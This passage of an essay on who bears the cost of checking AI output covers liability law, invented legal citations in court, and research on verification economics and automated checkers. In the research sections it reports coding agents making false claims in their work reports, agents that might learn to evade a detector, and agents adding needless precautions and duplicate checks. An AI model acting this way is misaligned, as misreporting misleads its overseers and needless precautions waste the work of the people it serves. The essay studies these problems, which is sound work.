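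The terms can also make users pay for other people's claims against the AI company. If someone sues OpenAI over an organization's use of its consumer services, the organization must cover OpenAI's costs, to the extent the law permits. Anthropic asks the same of individual users.

A German case shows that a company can be held responsible to people outside its contract with users. Techdirt reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The system had confused them with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of its linked sources. A Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction against repeating them. The publishers hadn't asked the question or relied on the answer, so a warning telling users to check the summaries would have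 done little to protect the publishers.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. That party will then take only the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

Suppose an assistant gives a million everyday answers a month, 2% of them are wrong, and each error costs someone $10. The total loss is $200,000 a month. The vendor could halve the error rate for $30,000 a month, which would save users $100,000. If users instead spent a minute checking each answer, at $30 an hour, their time would cost $500,000, and even if they caught 80% of the errors, they would save only $160,000. The vendor can therefore prevent errors more cheaply than users can, but if it bears none of the loss, it will pay for the improvement only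 if customers reward it for accuracy. They may not, because they find it hard to judge how accurate an assistant is.

Suppose a lawyer uses the improved assistant to find a case for a court filing. An error would cost $5,000, so a 1% error rate means an expected loss of $50. Looking up the case takes five minutes, or $20 of the lawyer's time. If that catches 80% of errors, it reduces the expected loss by $40. The lawyer can prevent the remaining errors more cheaply than the vendor, who doesn't know which answers will end up in court.

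If the vendor had to pay for everything, the lawyer's share of the loss would fall to zero, and by the earlier break-even formula he would stop checking. Many legal systems deal with this problem by reducing compensation when the injured person was careless. A vendor could then be liable for errors it should have prevented, while a user who skipped an easy check would bear part of the loss.

There is often a deployer between the vendor and the person who reads the answer. A deployer is a company that offers an AI system to its customers or uses one to produce work for them. An airline that installs a chatbot, for example, knows its own refund rules, so it can test whether the chatbot gets them right. It can also switch the chatbot off, and it can check an answer once for thousands of passengers.

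### Invented cases in court

Court rulings offer the best record of how the work of checking shifts between people, because judges write down what happened. The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyers cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The airline's lawyers and the judge had to search for decisions that didn't exist. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that two lawyers and their firm had to pay a $5,000 penalty. The money went to the court, so it didn't compensate the airline for its lawyers' time.

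The duty to check is older than AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. At a minimum, that inquiry includes reading the cases the document cites.

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute in New York, a lawyer named Steven Feldman repeatedly failed to check his citations. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that Feldman's brief cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed made-up quotations to eight real ones. He emailed Feldman a list of the errors. Feldman asked MacMull to run the corrected draft, which MacMull and the judge both understood as a request to check its citations. In effect, Feldman was asking another party's lawyer to do his checking for free. MacMull refused, and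 Feldman later criticized him for it.

Feldman said he had given up his subscription to a major legal database because of the cost, and hadn't had time to use one at a law library. Instead, he said, he had AI programs review the brief in three rounds. Judge Katherine Polk Failla doubted much of this account, but said Feldman would have broken Rule 11 even if it were true, because he hadn't read the cases. After she ordered him to explain, he filed two more documents with false citations.

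In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, so the client lost without a decision on its arguments. She wrote that the court and the other parties had all spent significant resources on the faulty filings, and she gave MacMull permission to apply for his fees. In what appears to be the same case, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

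An award of fees makes the person who skipped the checking pay for it, while a fine only punishes him. Courts sometimes order both. In a case described in Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026), two lawyers had to pay $1,000 each, and their firm had to pay $8,000 to the firm that had dealt with the invented cases. Neither remedy gives the court its time back or helps the client. The client in Feldman's case may have to sue for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out, and would then have to pay another lawyer.

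Several people may share the duty to check one document. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but sanctioned only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

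### Counting the cases

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 during the year, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider the total high.

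The decline may be smaller than it looks. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, 944 of the cases were decided before 2026. But Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of the older cases after that. He may also find more from recent months. The database can't include invented citations that nobody noticed. If the remaining errors are mostly real cases that the AI described wrongly, each one takes longer to check.

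Many of the people who file invented cases aren't lawyers. In a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 28 of the 50 newest entries involve people representing themselves, and none of these lists a financial penalty. Of the 18 entries that involve lawyers, nine list penalties, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) describes similar leniency in New York's state courts. The leniency is understandable, since a person without a lawyer may not know how to check a citation or have access to a legal database. But the other side still has to pay its lawyers to look for the invented cases, and it can't recover the money without a fee award.

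Specialist software doesn't remove the need to check. Three of the 18 lawyers' entries name AI products made for legal work. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that such tools have proved more fallible than their sellers suggested. In a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research systems that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, although newer versions may do better.

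Judges can miss invented cases too. In one Georgia criminal case, the database lists both a prosecutor and the trial judge as responsible for fabricated case law. The state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. When a decision is overturned, the parties may have to pay for part of the case twice.

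In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal with two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked them well enough but denied using generative AI to write that part. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never established where the citations came from. The court removed them and the arguments they supported, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, so it didn't need to investigate any software to decide who should have checked.

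### What lawyers can charge for checking

The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, advised lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) to understand what their generative AI tools can and can't do, and to check the output as closely as the tool and the task require. A lawyer who relies on the output without appropriate review may breach the duty of competence. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules.

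Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the time she spends, including time checking the AI's work. Suppose a brief used to take five hours at $300 an hour, or $1,500. With AI, the lawyer spends 15 minutes on the draft and two hours checking it, so she can charge $675, of which $600 is for checking. The client pays for the checking, but the total is less than half the old price.

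If she charges a fixed fee of $1,500 instead, she earns nothing extra for the two hours, so she gains by checking less. The opinion warns that keeping the old fixed fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. Under hourly billing, she earns more by checking longer, and a client can't easily tell how much checking the brief needed. The duty of competence has to limit the temptation to check too little, and the rule against unreasonable fees has to limit the temptation to bill for too much checking.

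### When the deployer pays

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide whether a customer should have checked a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. The airline refused to pay.

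Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have been much simpler than today's assistants. The tribunal's reasoning would apply just as well to a newer one, although other courts don't have to follow it.

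In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to give up its final payment under a contract with the Australian government because its report contained errors. The report, which cost about A$440,000, was on an automated system for penalizing welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte staff had used an OpenAI model. The government said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

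Deloitte could have checked the references more easily than anyone else, because its staff wrote the report and should have had the sources. Instead, Rudge checked them, though he was not a party to the contract. The refund went to the government, which had already accepted and published the report.

### Software under the EU's product liability rules

The European Union is replacing its 1985 product liability law with Directive 2024/2853, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, the new rules cover only products that companies first supply or bring into use after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law.

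An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused it.

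Above all, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. The $100 limit in a vendor's terms would have no effect on such a claim. But the directive covers only certain losses, which leaves out most of the burden of checking ordinary office work:

| What happens because of a defect in the software | Can the injured person claim? |
|---|---|
| A medical app gives a wrong dose and injures a patient | Yes |
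| A heating system's AI lets the pipes freeze and floods a home | Yes |
| An agent destroys someone's family photos | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
| A coding agent destroys a company's customer database | No, because the data is for professional use |
| An assistant recommends the wrong supplier and a firm overpays | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A reviewer spends an hour finding an invented source | No, because there is no injury or damage to property or data |

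Inside Privacy adds that the new rules cover psychological harm and property damage of any amount. Psychological harm has to be medically recognized, so annoyance at a bad answer doesn't count.

It is less clear whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective, and courts will have to decide. The directive's introductory text separates software from information and excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books. A vendor could argue that bad advice in a chat is information, like a mistake in a book. An injured user could reply that the software generated the advice and that producing safe answers is part of its function. In 2025, the European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate AI liability law, which might have helped with some claims outside the directive.

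Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). EU directives generally can't impose duties on private companies until a country has adopted them, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law for a while.

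### Better checking or more disclaimers

Liability is most likely to improve checking when the person held liable could have checked easily and can't pass the duty on. A lawyer, for example, can look up a case in minutes and can't meet that duty by telling the judge to verify everything. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's new court rule makes this explicit by requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

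The evidence that penalties stop lawyers from citing invented cases is weak. Pfefferkorn observes that lawyers kept filing them despite court orders, professional guidance and training. The number of these filings may now be falling, but if Charlotin is right, that is mostly because of better software. Sanctions may still have helped by giving law firms a reason to buy that software.

A company that can escape liability with a notice will probably add one. If Air Canada's chatbot had told customers to confirm every answer on the policy page, the airline would have had a better argument, and thousands of passengers would have had more to check. Many would have ignored the notice, as people tend to ignore general warnings. Courts could discourage companies from relying on such notices by asking whether a customer could realistically have done the check, and whether the company could have done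 it once for everyone.

Small losses are harder to deal with because few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If each error costs a customer $650 and one customer in a hundred claims it back, the company pays an average of $6.50 per error. It has little reason to spend $50 preventing an error, although doing so would save the customer $643.50 on average. A regulator's fine, or a group action on behalf of all its customers, could raise the company's share of the loss enough to make prevention worthwhile.

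## Economic growth limited by human checking, and machines that check

If a company pays for only a small part of the harm its AI causes, it has little reason to check the AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy of such companies. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, growth will depend on how much of that work people can check. The argument depends on the assumption that the time a person needs to check work is "fixed by biology", as MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) puts it.

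### Two costs and two limits

Catalini and colleagues place all the tasks in an economy on a line from 0 to 1 and give each task i two costs. The cost to automate is what a company pays to have an AI agent do the task:

c_A(i) = H(i) ÷ (K × A)

H(i) is the complexity of the task, K is the available computing power, and A is the public and private knowledge that agents can draw on. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate.

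The cost to verify is what the company pays to have a person check the result:

c_H(i) = w × t(i) ÷ S

Here w is the wage, t(i) is the time it takes to learn whether the result is right, and S is the checker's experience. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict the outcome. Suppose the wage is $60 an hour and it takes two hours to learn whether a result is right. A check then costs $120 if S is 1 and $60 if S is 2.

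A company uses an agent if c_A is below the wage w. It can afford to check the result if c_H is below its verification budget B, the most it will pay for a check. These two limits divide tasks into four zones. The zone names come from the paper, and the examples show roughly what might belong in each.

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
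| **An agent is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: a routine bug fix with thorough tests | Runaway Risk Zone: a large program that must have no hidden security holes |
| **A person is cheaper than an agent** | Human Artisan Zone: mending a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: mentoring a future chief executive |

To find the size of each zone, Catalini and colleagues add up the tasks that meet each condition. In these formulas, 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

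- Share of tasks that agents can do: m_A = ∫₀¹ 1[c_A(i) < w] di
- Share of tasks that people can verify: m_H = ∫₀¹ 1[c_H(i) < B] di
- Verifiable share, which meets both conditions: s_v = ∫₀¹ 1[c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B] di
- Measurability gap: Δm = m_A − m_H

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks. Agents can do 70 of them, people can afford to check 60, and 45 are in both groups. The measurability gap is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, but 25 tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents can do the work but people can't afford to check it. The gap understates the risk because it also subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but agents can't yet do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can even be negative, and that the risk comes from m_A − s_v, the share of tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone, which is 0.25 here.

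If computing becomes cheap enough for agents to do all 100 tasks, people can still check only 60. The verifiable share stops at 0.60 and the gap grows to 0.40. In the model, agents' work adds to useful output only if people can check it, so further growth in computing is worth much less unless people can check more.

### When skipping checks pays

Companies may still use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone. Suppose a company gains $50 each time an agent handles a task. The agent makes a mistake in 2% of tasks, and each mistake does $4,000 of harm, an average of $80 per task. A $30 check would catch every mistake, leaving a gain of $20. Without the check, the average harm exceeds the gain by $30, so society would be better off if nobody used the agent.

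If the company bears only a quarter of the harm, its expected loss is $20 per task. It makes $30 per task without checking and $20 with it, so it doesn't check, and other people lose an average of $60 per task. The company would check only if it bore more than 37.5% of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues call this kind of harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks useful until the damage appears. They estimate its size as

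X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L

L is the amount of work agents do, s_v here is the share of that work that people can verify, and τ is how closely the agents pursue what people want, from 0 to 1. Harm therefore grows as agents do more unchecked work and as they pursue what people want less closely.

Companies also check too little because they keep only part of the benefit. A company that finds a new kind of mistake and publishes a test for it helps its competitors too. Catalini and colleagues recommend stricter liability and compulsory insurance, and they expect some AI companies to compete by insuring their agents' results.

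### Losing the people who can check

Junior employees often learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work, which is also the work that companies tend to automate first. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simpler version of their model, experience changes each year by

T_m + T_sim − d × S

Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) ÷ d, where T_m is the share of time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the share they spend on deliberate practice, such as simulations, and d is the rate at which experience fades.

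Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 5. If agents take over three-quarters of the routine work, experience eventually falls to 2, and each check costs two and a half times as much. To prevent this, people would have to raise their practice time from 10% to 40%. The decline is slow, with experience still at about 3.1 after ten years, so a company that stops hiring juniors might not notice the problem until it is hard to fix.

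Experts may also train their own replacements, a problem the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". When a senior lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the correction can become training data for the next model. She is paid for the correction today, but it makes her work cheaper to automate later. She gains little by refusing, because another lawyer will probably supply similar corrections.

### Results that depend on assumptions

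Several results follow from these formulas by simple algebra. Agents can do more tasks as computing power grows, the verifiable share can't exceed the share people can verify, and less routine work means less experience unless practice makes up for it. But Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the formulas from data, so we can't use the model to determine how large the gap is or how fast it is growing.

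The widening gap comes mostly from the assumption that computing power affects the cost to automate but not, in the basic formula, the cost to verify. If software could do much of the checking, both costs would fall as computing power grew, and the gap might shrink.

Another assumption is that work adds nothing to useful output until someone checks it, even if the agent that did it always does exactly what people want. This is too strict. The office manager whose assistant was right 90% of the time could save time by skipping the check when a mistake would do little harm.

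The model also assigns waiting the same cost as working. If it takes five years to find out whether a plan worked, the formula sets the cost of checking it at five years of an expert's wages, reduced only by her experience. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that she remains responsible for the outcome throughout. But she can do other work in the meantime, so the formula probably exaggerates the cost of many slow checks.

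The argument about juniors depends on two assumptions. The first is that people gain no experience from checking AI output, since the formula for experience counts routine work and practice but not time spent checking. The second is that pay rises more slowly than experience. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues suggest that top experts' pay rises faster than their experience. In that case, the cost formula gives the opposite result, and losing experience would make checks cheaper.

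Other economic writing mostly disagrees about what will remain scarce. Catalini and colleagues contrast their view with that of Agrawal and colleagues, who argue that human judgment becomes more valuable as AI tools improve, making full automation less likely. Catalini and colleagues think agents will take over much of that judgment, leaving people to check the results.

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) compares the checking problem to the economist George Akerlof's account of markets where buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a checked report costs $110 to produce and is worth $150 to a buyer, while an unchecked one costs $20 and is worth $50. If half the reports are checked and buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $100 for any report. Sellers of checked reports then lose $10 on each one and leave the market, even though buyers would pay up to $150 for a report they knew had been checked.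 This could happen even if checking were fairly cheap, because a seller also needs a way to prove the check took place.

Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* accepts that checking can become the bottleneck when mistakes are costly and hard to see. One of its examples, METR's first trial, is weak evidence for a lasting limit because the tools it used are now so dated.

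### Software that checks work reports

The assumption that checking depends on human time is easiest to test where AI already does some of the checking. Yang and colleagues, who found false or unsupported claims in more than a third of coding agents' work reports, also built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to catch them. It picks out the claims in a report and compares each one with the record of what the agent did beforehand. Its instructions draw on the researchers' list of common problems, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the software. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

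The test covered 2,356 claims. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Same model with the simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

Yang and colleagues summarize the results with a measure called macro-F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, which for FaithDetector is 421 out of 463, or 90.9%. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it catches, 421 out of 484, or 87.0%. The F1 score is

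2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 88.9%. A program can't get a high F1 score by flagging everything, because its precision would be low, or by flagging only the most obvious cases, because its recall would be low. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%. Macro-F1, the average of the two scores, is 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request. It gives both kinds of claim equal weight, which matters because faithful claims are about four times as common, so a program could get most claims right while missing many of the unfaithful ones.

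A reviewer who reads only the claims that FaithDetector flagged has 463 to check instead of 2,356. At three minutes each, that takes about 23 hours instead of 118. Human checking time is therefore not fixed, at least for this task. But the reviewer would miss 63 unfaithful claims. To find them, she would have to read the other 1,893 claims, of which only one in 30 is unfaithful.

Some of FaithDetector's mistakes come from being too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a particular file, as the command normally does. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The test treats the researchers' own judgments as correct, so if they and FaithDetector made the same mistake, FaithDetector's answer would be scored as correct.

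Comparing a report with the record also can't reveal every fault in the work. FaithDetector might detect that the online shop's agent never tested a slow bank connection, but someone would still have to find the fault on the server. Yang and colleagues say the program should support reviewers, not replace them. They also warn that agents trained to pass an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

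Programs that check an agent's work seem to be much more accurate when they read the record of that work, not just the final response. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests a program that looks up evidence for each requirement of a task. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it had 94% precision and 97% recall, and cost 23% less to run than the strongest alternative. A program that judged only from the agent's final response did not exceed an F1 score of 70% with any of the eight models tested.

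### A proof that a computer checked

In mathematics, a program can do nearly all the checking. One example is Anthropic's 2026 computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. The mathematician Andrew Wiles first announced a proof in 1993, but reviewers found a gap that took about a year to repair.

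A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects a proof with a gap, even if the gap looks plausible to a person. People don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof or read all of it, but they do have to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any assumptions the proof makes.

That reading matters because a checker doesn't test whether the statement is the one people wanted. If the statement covered only n = 3, for example, the checker would accept a correct proof of a much weaker result. People also have to trust the checker, but they don't have to examine it again for each proof, because many proofs rely on the same program.

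A longer proof therefore adds very little human work. Catalini and colleagues themselves give mathematical proofs as an example of easy verification. It is unclear how many other tasks people can describe so exactly.

The online shop could write a rule that no order may lead to more than one charge, then use a program to try to prove that the code follows it. But someone would have to define what counts as the same order and remember to cover cases where the bank responds slowly. It is much harder to write an exact rule for a good supplier recommendation or a fair performance review.

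### Shared mistakes and too much trust

Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers. The cost to verify is then the lower of the human cost and a computing cost that falls as computing power grows. They add a penalty for AI checking, which they assume is large because a checker built like the agent it checks may make the same mistakes, but they don't measure its size.

Suppose an agent gets 10 results in 100 wrong. If a checker catches 90% of those mistakes, one gets through. If it shares many of the agent's blind spots and catches only 40%, six get through. A user who thinks the checker catches 90% when it catches 40% will trust the results far too much.

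FaithDetector's results don't measure how large this problem is, because the tool runs on an OpenAI model, while most of the agents in the sessions it checked probably ran on Anthropic's Claude models. A model checking its own reports might do worse. Using a different company's model doesn't always help, as the shared failures on the visual perception test showed.

According to MIT Sloan, Catalini recommends monitoring AI output and bringing people back in when needed. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and had an AI fact-checker search the web and judge whether each was accurate. It judged every sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed. People recruited online judged the same sentences, and careful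 human raters supplied the correct answers.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person at a time | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences by majority vote | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Overall the AI was more accurate than people, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer among people was right 71.3% of the time. With the AI's evidence, people reached 84.5%. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the low-confidence cutoff using the same sentences, though combining people with the AI also beat the AI alone at a range of other cutoffs.

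This arrangement takes much less human time. At the speeds recorded in the study, five judgments on each of the 1,918 sentences would take about 380 hours, and five on each of the 280 would take about 95 hours. Each judgment took longer in the later experiment, perhaps because the sentences were harder.

But about three-quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person checked, because the AI was confident about them. People who check only the uncertain cases can't catch the AI's confident mistakes. A company could also have people check a random sample of the confident answers, which would at least show how often those are wrong.

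The way the AI presented its help also mattered. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of the help with no help at all on the low-confidence sentences. People who saw only the AI's search results and quotations did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help) and no worse on those it had got wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly but did significantly worse than people without help on those it had got wrong. Many followed the AI despite having seen warnings that it could be wrong. This is direct evidence that people may check less carefully once they have seen a machine's verdict.

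People also got better at checking. Those working without help averaged 82.7% accuracy in a later round, up from 75.1%. This counts against the assumption that people learn nothing from checking, although some of the weaker participants may have dropped out. In that later round, the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference, and people who saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence together were less accurate than those working alone. Help that suits beginners may therefore get in the way of experienced checkers.

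### Agents that take needless precautions

Machine checking can also create work for people. A coding agent may run the same tests repeatedly, make backups nobody needs or add code to guard against errors that can't happen. Someone then has to wait for the agent or review the extra code.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 200 pairs of programming tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one fact, which makes a precaution unnecessary in one of them. For example, the project may already have a system that runs all the tests after every change, so the agent doesn't need to run them all itself. The researchers gave the tasks to eight models, for a total of 9,600 runs.

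Even when the fact was available, agents took the needless precaution in 11.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 58.7% (Claude Opus 5) of runs. Models that completed more tasks weren't reliably better at avoiding needless work. Of the runs with needless precautions, 92.7% still completed the task, so a test of the finished code would usually miss the problem.

Setting a limit in the instructions, such as how many times to repeat a test, helped most, reducing the rate of excessive checking from 78.5% to 26.4%. Telling agents that someone else was already responsible for a check made almost no difference (21.8% without this information and 20.9% with it). Agents may therefore keep duplicating checks that a reviewer or another program already does, unless the user sets a limit.

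Twenty experienced developers rated 800 of the successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. They would have accepted 78% of the ordinary runs as they were, but only 38% of those with needless precautions. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how long it would take to fix the rest. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts in 96.5% of the cases used to test it, decided which precautions were needless.

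### What computing can take over

Computers can do most of the work of comparing a result with an exact rule or a complete record. If a vendor runs these checks before it delivers an answer, it pays for them first, though it may recover some of the cost through its prices. If the customer runs them, the customer pays for the computing. Either way, the check may cost much less than a reviewer's time.

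People still have to write the rule, deal with the problems that software finds, as curl's maintainers did, and look for mistakes where the software reported high confidence that there were none. More computing can't immediately reveal all the flaws in a ten-year plan, although a good simulation might expose some early. If nobody insures the result, whoever relied on it may have to bear the loss.

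Even a small amount of human checking can limit growth if it rises with output. If software cuts the human time needed to check each piece of work by 80% and a company produces ten times as much, its employees will spend twice as long checking as before. When a computer checks a proof, by contrast, people can accept a much longer one with little extra reading. The limit that Catalini and colleagues describe is therefore most likely to hold for work that needs a fresh human judgment each time, especially if mistakes take years to appear.

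## What productivity estimates count and leave out

Software may take over some of the checking, but productivity estimates won't necessarily reflect the time this saves, because many of them never included checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an invented example. Two analysts use the same AI model to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and hands it over after six minutes. The careless analyst appears to save 84 minutes and the careful one only 56. But somebody will have to deal with the two wrong figures, and a study that stops timing when the brief is handed over leaves that work out.

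The main kinds of estimate differ in how much checking and repair they typically include:

| Kind of estimate | The user's checking | Other people's checking | Later repair | Unpaid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed tasks | Yes, until the clock stops | Usually not | Only before the clock stops | Usually not |
| Output counts, such as pull requests | Indirectly, because it leaves less time to produce more | Only if the count also covers the reviewers' output | Partly, but a repair may count as extra output | No, and unpaid overtime raises the count |
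| Worker surveys | If people remember it | Rarely | Rarely | Depends on the question |
| Chat or agent transcripts | Only what the record shows or a model guesses | No | Only within the recorded sessions | Only within the recorded sessions |
| National statistics | Yes, within recorded working hours | Yes, within recorded working hours | Yes, if paid, but some repairs count as output | Mostly not |

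### Where the clock stops

METR's first trial did not count the reviewers' time, and trials with assigned tasks usually miss later corrections too. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task just beyond what the AI model did well. Those with the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Lijo suggests auditing the finished work in both groups and reporting the extra errors beside the time saved. Together they give the cost per error at which the tool stops saving time:

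break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it breaks even when each extra error takes 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, to fix. If these errors take more than ten hours each to fix on average, the tool loses time overall, regardless of who fixes them.

Researchers who run timed studies also have to choose how to average the results. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 200-minute task to 150. The average of the two percentage changes is a 12.5% slowdown, but total time falls by 21%. An employer probably cares more about the total. When Lijo reanalyzed the 246 tasks in METR's first trial, the slowdown was 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average.

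Output counts reflect a developer's checking indirectly, since someone who spends the morning checking has less time to write code. But if an AI-written change introduces two bugs, the fixes may add two more pull requests to the count. Results also depend on the stage at which researchers count. Chen and Stratton, for example, found a clear rise in pull requests but not in finished work.

Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce pull requests without AI. The pull requests were those that 41 core contributors had merged into OpenAI's public Codex project. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of human work, up from 2% a year earlier. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

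Epoch AI treats these figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. It also didn't measure the time contributors or reviewers spent. Anyone reviewing one of those days' work by hand would have had to check more than a full day of an engineer's output.

### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Economy-wide estimates usually combine the share of work that AI affects with the average saving on that work. *Queue & AI* (2026) warns that this method can overstate what organizations gain, because errors that pass review create work later.

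Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, for 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with Claude. On average, the estimates were about 90 minutes without AI and about 80% less time with it. Anthropic calculated that if the whole US economy adopted current models over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

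METR reconstructs the calculation in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). People regularly used Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages. An 80% cut in time makes those tasks five times as fast, so the gain in output is

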